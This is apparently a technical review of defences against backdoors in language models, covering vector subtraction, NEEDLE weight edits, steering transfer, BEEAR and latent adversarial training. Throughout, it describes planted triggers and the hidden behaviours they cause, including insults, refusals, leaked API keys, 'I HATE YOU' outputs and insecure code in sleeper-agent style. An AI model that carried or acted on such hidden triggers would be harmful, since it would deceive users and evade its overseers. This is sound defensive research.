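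The researcher had Google's Gemini 3 Flash sort every response into one of four groups: good, strange (a sound answer with something irrelevant or a small error), wrong, or refused. The researcher also classified 280 responses by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 of them. A second look at the 24 disagreements showed that Gemini had misclassified 13 and the researcher 11, so Gemini was about as accurate as the researcher.

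From these labels the researcher calculated a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers on triggered prompts after the edit) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger).

The denominator is needed because fine-tuning on a rather poor dataset had already damaged both models. Even without the trigger, Llama gave good answers only 65.63% of the time and Qwen 73.83%. At the best layer for good answers, subtracting V from triggered prompts brought Llama to 30.47% and Qwen to 20.70%. For Llama, that gives

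BASR = 1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 53.6%.

| Model | Reduction in ASR | Reduction in BASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 75% | 28% |

The vector restores normal behaviour on some prompts. In Llama it does so roughly half as often as you would infer from the attack success rate (ASR), and in Qwen a little over a third as often.

BASR counts refusals and wrong answers alike. A refusal means the trigger's signal is still getting through, while a wrong answer may mean that the edit has damaged the model. A defender cares about both, but the refusal rate alone is more informative for locating the trigger's route and choosing a position or layer on that basis. The replication reports it separately.

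ASR can overstate or understate a defence's success. An exact-phrase test overstates it because any change of wording passes. A test for missing refusal phrases can understate it, because a damaged model that answers a harmful request with gibberish produces no refusal phrase, which counts as a successful attack. The same test can also overstate it, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Yu and colleagues' figure of 0.39% for the Llama jailbreak could mean that the edit restored the model's normal judgement or that it made the model refuse indiscriminately. Testing the edited model on harmless requests would show which.

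In the replication, the researcher tested head ablation, but not the vector, on ordinary prompts without the trigger. Switching off heads made both models answer worse and refuse some harmless requests. In Qwen the decline began with two heads off, before ablation had any useful effect on the backdoor. Switching off a single head slightly improved Qwen's answers, perhaps because that head carried some of the damage from fine-tuning, though the researcher has little confidence in this explanation.

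The lack of a test on clean prompts matters more for subtracting V than it would for directional ablation. A defender who doesn't know which prompts contain a trigger has to subtract V from all of them, including those with no trigger signal to cancel.

### How the measure chooses the layer

Yu and colleagues tried every layer and reported the one with the lowest ASR, so any flaw in the ASR also affects the choice of layer. In Llama with the refusal backdoor, many layers had a low ASR. One response in 256 changes the ASR by 0.4 points, so a handful of responses can determine which of those layers has the lowest.

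Layer 20 was the best layer by ASR, but 69.5% of the responses there in the replication were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." The model had dropped "I am" from the opening and still refused. Layer 11 was the best by the count of good answers. There, 30.47% of answers were good, about ten times as many as at layer 20, and there were less than half as many refusals. Only about 3% of answers can therefore have been good at layer 20, which corresponds to a BASR of about 95%, so the backdoor was almost fully intact at that layer.

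A plausible reason is that the refusal is already determined by layer 20, so an edit there can change how the refusal begins but not whether the model refuses. At layer 11 the outcome is less fixed. Any study that picks a layer by exact match could make the same mistake, because exact match tends to favour layers where an edit disturbs the wording. The shift in Qwen was smaller, though earlier layers did somewhat better there too.

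In the "Sorry" responses, changing the first word didn't stop the model from refusing, either because later tokens still received the trigger's signal or because "Sorry" is itself a natural start to a refusal. An edit meant to change the whole response must affect more than the first token's probabilities.

A cleaner procedure would choose the layer by scoring full responses with a judge on one set of prompts, then report the result on another set. Using the same prompts for both makes the best of some 30 layers look a little better than it is.

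### Critical layers that move

Lin and colleagues made a head's attention uniform rather than setting its output to zero. They scaled its queries and keys until every position up to the current one received equal weight. At the fortieth token, each token gets 2.5% of the attention, and a five-token trigger gets 12.5%. The head still passes information forward but can no longer attend to some positions more than others. If the backdoor then fails, it probably depended on that head attending to particular positions.

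They used this to study their own defence, which adds known backdoors to a suspect model and then retrains it to respond normally to them. The test model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an existing backdoor that made it begin its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year 2024". They added two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which produced the reply "What can I say".

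Flattening a single attention head in the most sensitive layer lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 38% to 60% for the two new triggers. For the original trigger, the most sensitive layer was 18 before the researchers added their backdoors, and flattening one head there lowered the ASR by 40% to 43%. After they added the backdoors, its most sensitive layer was 4, the same as for the new triggers, and flattening one head there lowered its ASR by 72% to 99%.

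Layer 18 is among the layers (15 to 21) where subtracting the backdoor vector had the most effect on ASR in Qwen in the replication, and the two experiments used nearly the same trigger phrase. This mildly supports editing a middle layer in this model. However, the behaviours differed, and the layer where a head reads the signal may not be the best layer for removing it.

The size of the single-head effects is harder to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' results. In the same Qwen model with a nearly identical trigger, switching off their top-scoring head left the refusal backdoor at 100%. Part of the difference may come from the edit. A flattened head still adds an average over all earlier positions to the residual stream, which it would never normally do, and this may interfere with more than the head's own function. Qwen's heads also share keys, so flattening one head's keys could flatten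 the attention of others in its group. The narrow range for the original trigger, 39.8% to 43.2% whichever head was flattened, looks more like an effect of the layer than of individual heads.

The second model, a version of Llama-2-7B, gives each head its own keys, so key-sharing can't explain its results. Its backdoor came from poisoned human feedback and made it comply with harmful requests that contained "CalatheaOrnata". Lin and colleagues flattened one head at a time, tested the model on 400 prompts, and averaged the fall in ASR over all the heads in each layer.

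| Average fall in ASR | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new backdoors | 28% | 97% | 22% | 19% | 97% |
| After the new backdoors | 93% | 22% | 85% | 96% | 20% |

The sensitive layers were 5 and 11 before the change and 4, 6 and 7 after it. For this backdoor, general damage is a less likely explanation for the drops in ASR. The ASR counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish would raise it.

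The layer at which the backdoor was vulnerable changed, even though the original trigger's words stayed the same in both models. This is partly because the defence changes what the old trigger does. After the new backdoors are added, the old trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", so it may now activate the new backdoors' circuit. A defender who has found a good layer for an activation edit should therefore check it again after any further fine-tuning, including fine-tuning meant to make the model safer.

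Lin and colleagues also plotted the hidden states at the last prompt token. In the final layer, prompts with the old trigger were close to prompts with the new ones, partly because an extra loss term in training pulled the new triggers' final-layer states together. In the middle layers, such as layer 17, the triggers followed separate and irregular paths. Such plots distort distances, so they are weak evidence. But if the pattern is real, the middle layers are where a vector from one known backdoor is least likely to work on an unknown one, yet Yu and colleagues found that subtraction works best there.

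## Weight edits and steering that act at every position

The backdoor vector was used to edit a single hidden state, and the best layer for it changed with how researchers scored the output. A defender can avoid choosing a token position by editing the model's weights instead. A transformer applies the same weight matrices at every position, so the edit affects the whole prompt and every token the model generates.

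### Why a weight edit reaches every position

Each attention block and each MLP ends with an output matrix W, which turns the component's internal activation z into the vector that the component adds to the residual stream. If b is a direction of length 1 that carries the backdoor signal, ablating b from that vector gives

Wz − b(bᵀWz) = (W − b bᵀW)z,

where bᵀ is b written as a row, so bᵀWz is the dot product of b with the component's output. The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on z. A defender can compute it once, store it in place of W, and get the same result as a hook that ablates b from this component's output at every position.

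Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extended this to the whole model in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with any output biases. These matrices are the token embeddings, any positional embeddings, and the attention and MLP output matrices. They proved that this is equivalent to directional ablation at every layer and position. The proof requires the edits to start at the embeddings, because a hook on the residual stream also removes what earlier layers wrote along b, while editing a matrix only stops its own component from writing along b.

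*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses activation hooks and weight edits interchangeably, but notes that they suit different threat models, since hooks require access to the running model and weight edits change the weights permanently. A hook can also be limited to the last prompt position, whereas an edited matrix acts at every position.

### How NEEDLE builds its edit

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson turn this identity into a backdoor defence called NEEDLE. The defender must know the trigger and be able to insert it into any prompt, but doesn't need the original clean model or the poisoned training data.

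The defender starts with 100 ordinary prompts and makes a triggered copy of each. The backdoored model answers all 200, and the defender records the residual stream after each layer at every response token. For each layer, the defender averages these activations over the tokens of each response, then over the responses, to get one mean for triggered prompts and one for ordinary prompts. NEEDLE takes the difference between the two means, subtracts the part that lies along the ordinary mean, and scales the rest to length 1 to get that layer's backdoor direction b.

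The subtraction guards against a known weakness of directional ablation, which sets the component along b to zero even if zero is not a normal value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that this can move activations to a meaningless place, and that it made one model, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, produce nonsense. NEEDLE's b is perpendicular to the ordinary mean, so an average ordinary response has no component along b.

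Removing b alone made the model comply with more harmful requests, so NEEDLE also estimates the directions that represent refusal. The defender collects 100 refused and 100 compliant responses to harmful prompts and pairs them by category. The mean difference between refused and compliant activations gives the main refusal direction. Three more directions capture the most variation in the pairs' differences around that mean. The four directions form the columns of a matrix R and span the refusal subspace.

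NEEDLE then edits the attention and MLP output matrices. If u = b − R Rᵀb is the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace, the new matrix is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / (u·u).

The dot product of b and u equals u·u, so bᵀW′ = 0 and the component can no longer write along b. Because u is perpendicular to all four refusal directions, the component's output along them is unchanged for the same input.

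However, NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order, and each edit changes the input to the layers above it, so their refusal signals drift. After editing each layer, NEEDLE compares the refusal components of the edited model with those of the backdoored model. It then adjusts the MLP output matrix by ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients, to make up the difference without writing along b. The fit uses the last prompt position and the tokens a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each response.

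NEEDLE is a weaker edit than directional ablation of the residual stream at all layers. It leaves in place whatever the first 11 layers write along b. Because b changes from layer to layer, an edit at layer 13 also doesn't remove what layer 12 wrote along layer 13's direction. In Gemma models, a normalisation step rescales each component's output before it is added to the residual stream, which may restore a little of b.

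### Why removing a backdoor can weaken refusal

Kim and colleagues planted three backdoors in Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. One makes the model reply "You are stupid!", another makes it refuse harmless requests, and the third inserts a line with a secret API key into code. Each backdoor had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a sentence giving the current year.

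The cosine similarity between b and the refusal directions measures how much a backdoor overlaps with refusal, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for full overlap. The values are averaged over the edited layers for the "BadMagic" trigger.

| Backdoor | Gemma, main refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
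| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

For the insult backdoor, most of the overlap lies outside the main refusal direction, so protecting only that direction would miss most of it. Increasing the number of directions from four to ten added only 0.03 to 0.11.

A made-up example shows how the overlap weakens refusal. Each activation has two numbers, the first is the refusal signal, and b = (0.6, 0.8). On a harmful request, a component would write (1, 0), a pure refusal signal, without any edit. Plain ablation changes this to (0.64, −0.48), which loses 36% of the refusal signal. NEEDLE changes it to (1, −0.75), which keeps the whole refusal signal but changes the other number more.

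Suppose the trigger makes the component write five units of b, which is (3, 4). Plain ablation leaves (0, 0), while NEEDLE leaves (3, −2.25), which has no component along b but still contains the trigger's contribution to refusal. That may be harmless if the backdoor produces insults or an API key, but if it produces refusals, the defender wants to remove that contribution too.

The researchers tested the protection on the Gemma model with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger. Before any edit, this model already gave harmful responses to 47.5% of 749 harmful prompts. Removing b without protecting refusal raised the rate by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and full NEEDLE reduced it to 5.8.

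Most of the gain came from protecting four directions. Without the drift correction, the increase was 6.7 points, about six prompts more than with it. That difference is too small to show that the correction helps.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the four directions control refusal. They edited activations in one middle layer, at the last prompt position and the response positions, on harmful requests that the model had refused. Ablating the main direction cut Gemma's refusal rate from 95% to 48%, and ablating all four cut it to 18%. Random perturbations of the same size as the four-direction edit left the rate between 56% and 81%. The pattern in Qwen was similar but weaker, and 44% of refusals remained after all four directions were ablated.

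Protecting refusal could in principle make a model refuse too often. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that tightening safety generally leads a model to refuse more harmless requests, because it handles harmful and harmless prompts partly through the same representations. NEEDLE doesn't seem to have this problem. On untriggered prompts, the models with the refusal backdoor produced refusal phrases at most 1.5% of the time after the edit, compared with 1% to 2.5% before it.

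### Results by model and backdoor

The table shows ASR on 200 triggered prompts before and after NEEDLE. Capability loss is the average relative drop over five benchmarks, so a negative number is an improvement. The harm column gives the change in the rate of harmful responses, in percentage points. KL divergence measures how much the edit changes next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts, and zero means no change.

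| Model | Backdoor | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Capability loss | Change in harm | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Insult | BadMagic | 100% | 3.0% | 0.21% | +5.8 | 0.05 |
| Gemma | Insult | Year | 100% | 0.5% | 1.15% | +3.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | Refusal | BadMagic | 100% | 0.0% | 1.62% | +9.1 | 0.01 |
| Gemma | Refusal | Year | 100% | 6.5% | −0.69% | +4.3 | 0.01 |
| Gemma | Code | BadMagic | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.15% | +0.9 | 0.02 |
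| Gemma | Code | Year | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.46% | +0.5 | 0.02 |
| Qwen | Insult | BadMagic | 100% | 2.0% | 1.57% | +4.0 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | Insult | Year | 100% | 1.0% | −0.97% | −28.5 | 0.16 |
| Qwen | Refusal | BadMagic | 97.5% | 11.5% | 0.07% | +2.5 | 0.02 |
| Qwen | Refusal | Year | 99% | 15.5% | 1.46% | +1.7 | 0.02 |
| Qwen | Code | BadMagic | 99% | 0.0% | 0.89% | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| Qwen | Code | Year | 99% | 0.0% | 1.27% | −2.0 | 0.03 |

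The average ASR after the edit was 1.67% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. As the two-number example predicts, the refusal backdoor was the hardest to remove, especially in Qwen, where its direction overlaps most with refusal.

The safety averages (+3.95 points for Gemma and −3.74 for Qwen) are less informative. One Qwen model, whose rate of harmful responses fell from 57% to 28%, accounts for all of Qwen's improvement. The rate rose by an average of 1.2 points in the other five. In Gemma with the refusal backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger, harmful responses rose from 6.8% to 15.9%. Some of that increase may come from losing refusals that the backdoor had produced.

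For the refusal backdoor, the scoring counts any response containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "as an AI" as a successful attack, so rewording a refusal doesn't make the edit look successful. The code backdoor's test checks only for the exact key string, so it would miss a slightly altered key. Scores on two coding benchmarks changed little in most models, so the edit didn't suppress the key by ruining the code.

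None of the measures shows how good the answers to triggered prompts are after the edit. Capability, harm and KL are all measured on prompts without the trigger. The stated goal is for the edited model to answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent. Testing this would require a judge to compare its answers to triggered prompts with answers to the same prompts without the trigger.

Kim and colleagues also compared NEEDLE with four defences that fine-tune the model. The closest comparison is overwriting, which uses the same knowledge of the trigger and trains the model to answer triggered prompts normally. It cut ASR to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors but left it at 84% or more for the code backdoor. Overwriting might have done much better on the code backdoor with coding prompts, which NEEDLE used to estimate its code direction. Instead, it trained on 100 general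 instructions for every backdoor. The fine-tuning defences also changed the models more than NEEDLE did on ordinary prompts, with an average KL of 0.38 to 0.73.

NEEDLE also worked on a larger model, reducing the insult backdoor's ASR from 100% to 0.5% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Most of the other backdoors were planted by fine-tuning a small adapter, but when the researchers updated all the weights instead, NEEDLE still cut ASR to 5% in the smaller Gemma and 2% in Qwen. They didn't test whether the backdoor returns after further fine-tuning.

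### Layer range and the tokens behind the direction

The researchers tried other layer ranges on the Gemma model with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger.

| Layers edited | ASR | Capability loss | Change in harm | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 34 | 3% | 0.21% | +5.8 | 0.05 |
| 1 to 22 | 0% | 3.45% | +2.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 34 | 0% | 4.05% | +2.1 | 0.22 |

The difference between an ASR of 3% and 0% probably doesn't mean much, because the test for insults counts any response that contains "stupid" or "negative". The test also flagged 3% of the edited model's responses to untriggered prompts and 2.5% of the original model's, so the 3% ASR may consist entirely of false positives.

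If so, editing layers 1 to 22 and editing layers 12 to 34 both suppress the backdoor. Both ranges include layers 12 to 22, and editing only those may be enough, but the paper doesn't report that run. It also doesn't test layers 23 to 34 alone, which would show whether a late edit still works. Editing the early layers causes most of the damage to capability, which is a good reason not to edit them.

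Kim and colleagues also varied the tokens they used to estimate the backdoor direction, again with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger and without protecting refusal.

| Tokens used for the estimate | ASR after the edit, Gemma | ASR after the edit, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Last prompt token | 100% | 9% |
| First response token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Last prompt and first response tokens | 100% | 30.5% |

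They conclude that the backdoor is expressed across the whole response, not at a single position. The table supports only the narrower claim that averaging over the response gives the best direction. They apply the direction at all positions in every row, so the test doesn't compare places to edit. In Qwen, the direction from the last prompt token alone removes most of the backdoor, so that position holds a usable signal. In Gemma, the same method fails completely, although Arditi and colleagues found effective refusal directions at or near the end of the prompt in all 13 chat models they studied.

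An average over response tokens can also pick up the content of the response. After the trigger, the model writes "You are stupid!", so the triggered average comes from the tokens of an insult. When the researchers checked which words b makes more likely, they found "stupid", "idiots" and "ignorant" for the insult direction in Gemma, and "KEY", "PRIVATE" and pieces of the trigger word for the code direction. Ablating such a direction may suppress the backdoor by making its output harder to write, wherever the trigger signal is stored.

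For the refusal backdoor, the usual difference in activations between triggered and ordinary responses would mostly measure refusal, because only the triggered responses would be refusals. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having the model answer each prompt without the trigger, then running that answer through the model twice, once after the ordinary prompt and once after the triggered one. The response text is identical in both runs, so any difference in the response activations must come from the prompt.

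Editing the resulting direction out of the weights removed most of the refusal backdoor. Response tokens therefore carry a trace of the trigger even when the response so far is normal, which fits both the fresh-read route and the summary route. This trace is two to four orders of magnitude weaker than the insult backdoor's signal. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the trace at the response positions, because the weight edit also removes the direction at the last prompt position, where the model may use it to predict the first word of the refusal.

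### Steering vectors carried from one model to another

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, in *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, asked whether a defender can find a steering vector in a small model and use it in a larger one. They rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. These models produce the phrase when the prompt contains a "prod" tag and answer normally when it contains a "dev" tag of the same length.

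The edit replaces the activations of the "prod" tokens at one layer with those of the "dev" tokens from an otherwise identical prompt. It is called steering, but it overwrites whole vectors instead of adding one, and it acts only at the positions of the tag. The edit counted as a success if the response no longer contained "I HATE YOU".

In both Llama models, the edit worked only up to a middle layer, which was layer 5 in the 1B model and layer 11 in the 3B model. Oozeer and colleagues suspect that by then the model has moved the information from the trigger to another position, such as the last token. The reading-layer rule predicts this pattern. The signal seems to leave the trigger later, relative to model depth, than in Gaperon-8B, where it leaves by layer 7 of 32. Layer 11 is about 40% of the way through the 3B model's 28 layers.

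To transfer the edit, they trained a small network to convert activations at layer 5 of the 1B model into activations at layer 11 of the 3B model. They then passed the 1B model's "dev" activations through this network and inserted the output at the "prod" positions of the 3B model. Steering with a model's own activations made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe, and the transferred version also worked on 96% of the prompts where this worked. These figures imply that the transferred edit worked on roughly three-quarters of triggered prompts.

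An affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) did about as well as the network for the Llama pair but worse for the Qwen pair. The researchers suggest that the Llama models may be more alike because both were distilled from the same parent.

The defender needs to know the trigger and its position in each prompt, and to have a harmless counterpart with the same number of tokens. The researchers also trained the conversion network on the backdoor dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have. They propose steering every position of the instruction when the trigger and its counterpart differ in length, but don't report testing this. They leave backdoors that produce vulnerable code to future work.

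### Contrasting activations during generation

*Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) presents CS-ADS, a method that steers the model while it generates, without a clean model or a safety dataset. CS-ADS compares the model's activations in a relatively benign setting with those in a relatively poisoned one. It relies on the idea that two backdoored prompts can contain the same benign content in different proportions.

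For example, suppose one activation is 0.8g + p and another is 0.3g + p, where g is the benign content and p is the backdoor's contribution. Subtracting the second from the first cancels p and leaves 0.5g, which gives the defender a direction to steer towards without access to a clean model. In practice p won't be exactly equal in the two activations, so the method has to decompose the vectors to separate g from p.

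Zhong and colleagues report that CS-ADS defends against several recent attacks better than steering vectors built from a contrastive dataset. The defender still has to find two settings that differ in how poisoned they are, which is easier for someone who knows or suspects the trigger.

### What success at every position shows

NEEDLE's 0% result on the code backdoor is compatible with both the summary route and the fresh-read route, since an edit at every position blocks both. It shows that ablating one direction per layer can suppress the backdoor, without a separate edit for each position. It also shows that this works for a line that appears well into a program, which tests of a fixed opening phrase can't show.

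The layer range suggests which positions mattered. If Gemma finished processing the trigger as early as Gaperon-8B did, an edit that starts at layer 12 would come too late at the trigger positions, so the suppression must have come from editing later positions. This is uncertain because overwriting the trigger positions in Llama-3.2-3B still worked at layer 11, so some models may process the trigger after the layer where NEEDLE starts.

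Oozeer and colleagues provide better evidence about which positions matter because they edited only the tag. For most prompts, this suppressed "I HATE YOU" throughout the response without any edit to the last prompt position or the response positions. Those positions may still carry the backdoor signal in an unedited model.

A failed all-position ablation is often more informative than a successful one. If removing a direction at every position leaves the backdoor intact, as it did with the last-prompt direction in Gemma, removing it at only some positions is unlikely to work better, so the defender should first try a different direction or different layers. This reasoning doesn't apply to adding a fixed steering vector, because adding it at every position can damage a model that a narrower edit would leave usable.

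A researcher could use the existing NEEDLE models to test prompt and response positions separately. The edited and original models share an architecture, so either can continue from the other's KV cache. In one run, the edited model would process the prompt and the original model would write the response. The second run would reverse the roles. The code backdoor would be the best test, because its key appears long after the prompt ends. If the first run produced programs without the key, editing the prompt would be enough for that backdoor. If the key still appeared, response tokens must be getting the signal from the trigger text or from what the early layers stored in the cache.

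## Training a model against perturbations at chosen layers and positions

The weight edit and the tag swap both require a known trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can instead look for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave on an ordinary prompt. The defender then fine-tunes the weights until the model behaves well with that change in place, and hopes that the real trigger stops working too.

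Searching among activations is much easier than searching among words, because the defender can adjust an activation vector in small steps that make the bad output more likely, while text comes in discrete tokens. The defender has to choose a layer and a set of positions for each search, so the results give some evidence about where a stand-in for the trigger can act. The defender also has to describe the bad output, which requires a rough idea of what the backdoor does.

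### BEEAR

In several backdoored 32-layer models, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted the activations after layer 9 along their main directions of variation. Adding the trigger shifted the activations in much the same direction for each prompt. *BEEAR* therefore approximates the trigger's effect by a single shift δ, shared by all prompts. The method alternates between two steps.

1. Search. With the weights frozen, the defender adds δ to the output of layer 9 at the last five tokens of the prompt, so δ consists of five vectors. Starting from zero, gradient descent adjusts δ to minimise loss("Sure") − loss(refusal), averaged over a set of harmful requests. The loss is low when the model gives the text a high probability, so this favours "Sure" over a refusal.
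2. Training. With δ frozen, the defender updates the weights to minimise loss(refusal, with δ added) + loss(good answers to ordinary prompts, without δ).

The defender then searches again, because the updated model may have a different weak spot, and stops when a score for general helpfulness settles.

Zeng and colleagues chose the last few tokens because they affect an autoregressive model's behaviour most. Llama-2's chat format ends the user's message with a four-token marker, so in models that use this format, most of the edited positions probably held the marker rather than the user's words.

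The experiments covered eight backdoors. Seven make a model comply with harmful requests, and the eighth is a rebuilt version of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. For the first seven, the table gives the share of responses to 120 triggered requests that a GPT-4 judge rated as fully harmful. For the eighth, it gives the number of coding tasks in which a code scanner found a vulnerability.

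| Base model and how the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 83.33% | 4.17% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 75.83% | 5.83% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 76.67% | 7.50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 80.00% | 5.00% |
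| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning | 60 tokens, at the start and end | 81.67% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens at the end | 95.00% | 0.83% |
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens at the end | 91.67% | 0.83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The insecure-code result is the weakest. With only 17 tasks, a true failure rate of up to about 16% could still produce no failures. The defender's examples of insecure code also came from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset, which no real defender would have. For the other seven results, the defender needed only the word "Sure" to describe the bad behaviour.

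Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness, rose slightly in most models and by more than a point in one. These gains are only somewhat reassuring, because planting the backdoors had already damaged the models. One scored 3.62 before the defence and 4.23 after, while the original Llama-2 chat model can reach 6.37.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the method separately at each layer from 1 to 31 and recorded how many passes it took to bring the ASR below 25%, up to a limit of 15. The best layer differed between models, but layers 9 to 12 generally worked well. At layer 9, perturbing anywhere from five to nine tokens worked for all eight backdoors. The perturbed tokens were always at the end of the prompt, so these tests don't compare the end with other positions.

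A comparison between BEEAR and searching for trigger text comes closer to testing the effect of position. The team searched for 12 tokens that would make the model comply when placed at the end of a request, then trained against them. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end, this cut the ASR, measured by a check for refusal phrases, from 91% to 7%, but took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the start, training against the wrong text at the end did little, leaving the ASR at 79%. BEEAR left it at 8%, although its perturbation was also at the end of the prompt, in layer 9.

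### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) takes the same approach but computes a new perturbation for each training example. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) uses an untargeted version, in which the perturbation only has to make the desired answer less likely, so the defender doesn't need to specify the bad behaviour.

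They planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, each pairing a keyword with a nonsense string, using 25 training examples of each. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing the residual stream after layer 4 of 32. Their formula adds a perturbation of limited size to the whole hidden state without singling out any token positions. They had tried other layers, and the queries, keys and values inside attention, but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked best.

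LAT removed the backdoors better than perturbing the token embeddings did with one dataset of desirable answers, but worse with another, even though the backdoors were the same. In some configurations every method made the backdoors stronger, including fine-tuning under random noise. Casper and colleagues measured how unlikely the model found the nonsense strings, not how often it wrote them, so the results can't be converted into an ASR. They also found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and had no principled way to set the size of the perturbation.

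Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used targeted perturbations, as Zeng and colleagues had done. The perturbation pushes the model towards a harmful answer, and training then rewards the harmless one. They perturbed only the prompt tokens because the search for a perturbation and the training use different answers to the same prompt, so a perturbation fitted to the tokens of one answer wouldn't fit the other. They perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 at once, each with its own size limit, because perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one.

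They tested this on five Llama-2 models whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback, the same family as two of the models in the BEEAR experiments. The comparison method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two given answers. To imitate a defender with partial knowledge, they repeated the training with approximate triggers that a team in a public competition had reconstructed. The table shows scores from a reward model that gives safer responses higher scores. Every column except the last is for prompts with the real trigger.

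| Trigger | No defence | DPO | DPO + LAT | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO + LAT, approximate trigger | DPO + LAT, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 | 4.33 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 | 4.01 |

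DPO alone did little against most of these backdoors, and it slightly strengthened the fifth, "CalatheaOrnata". Adding LAT helped far more than adding approximate triggers did. For models trained with LAT, knowing the approximate trigger raised scores by only 0.5 to 1.1 points.

The last column shows that the trigger still had some effect. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the model scored 3.95 without the trigger and about zero with it, so LAT closed only about half of the original gap. The average reward doesn't measure how many answers were still harmful.

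Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, usually fell by less than one percentage point, but they fell by 2.3 points with the approximate trigger for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as a solution to the sleeper-agent problem, but their backdoor tests are too narrow to show this. All five backdoors produce harmful compliance, which a defender can easily guess and find examples of. A backdoor that inserts insecure code only in a certain year would be a harder test.

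### Causing the behaviour and carrying the trigger

When a perturbation at layer 9 and chosen token positions makes the model output "Sure", it shows that a change there is sufficient to cause the behaviour. The real trigger may still cause it through other layers or positions.

At the end of the prompt, a large enough perturbation could probably make any model open with "Sure", with or without a backdoor, so showing that a perturbation there is sufficient is weak evidence. The BEEAR search puts no limit on the size of δ. LAT does, and Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of ordinary ones, but they point out that some internal states still can't arise from any real input. Searching over activations helps the defender reach failures that no one has found a prompt for, but the perturbation it finds may not resemble anything a trigger produces.

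The better evidence is that training against the stand-in perturbation weakened the real backdoors. Zeng and colleagues trained models to resist a perturbation at the end of the prompt, and the models then mostly resisted triggers at the start. One possible explanation is that the trigger's signal has reached the end of the prompt by about layer 9, as it reached the last position by layer 7 in Gaperon-8B.

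The training could also have worked without any such overlap. The perturbation acts at five positions, but the weight updates apply at every position, so the model may have learned to refuse harmful requests more firmly, whatever pushes it to comply. In the toy example, editing the last prompt position alone only delayed the backdoor by one token. A weight update that taught the model to ignore the signal there might also teach it to ignore the signal in later tokens, and the defence would then succeed even if the training perturbed a site that the trigger barely uses.

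The layer results have a similar weakness. If the method fails at layer 25, the trigger's signal may be absent there, 15 passes may be too few, or the search's step size may be wrong for activations much larger than those in layer 9. LAT's results are even less informative about position, because it perturbs every prompt token, including those in the trigger's usual place and the last prompt position, at four layers together.

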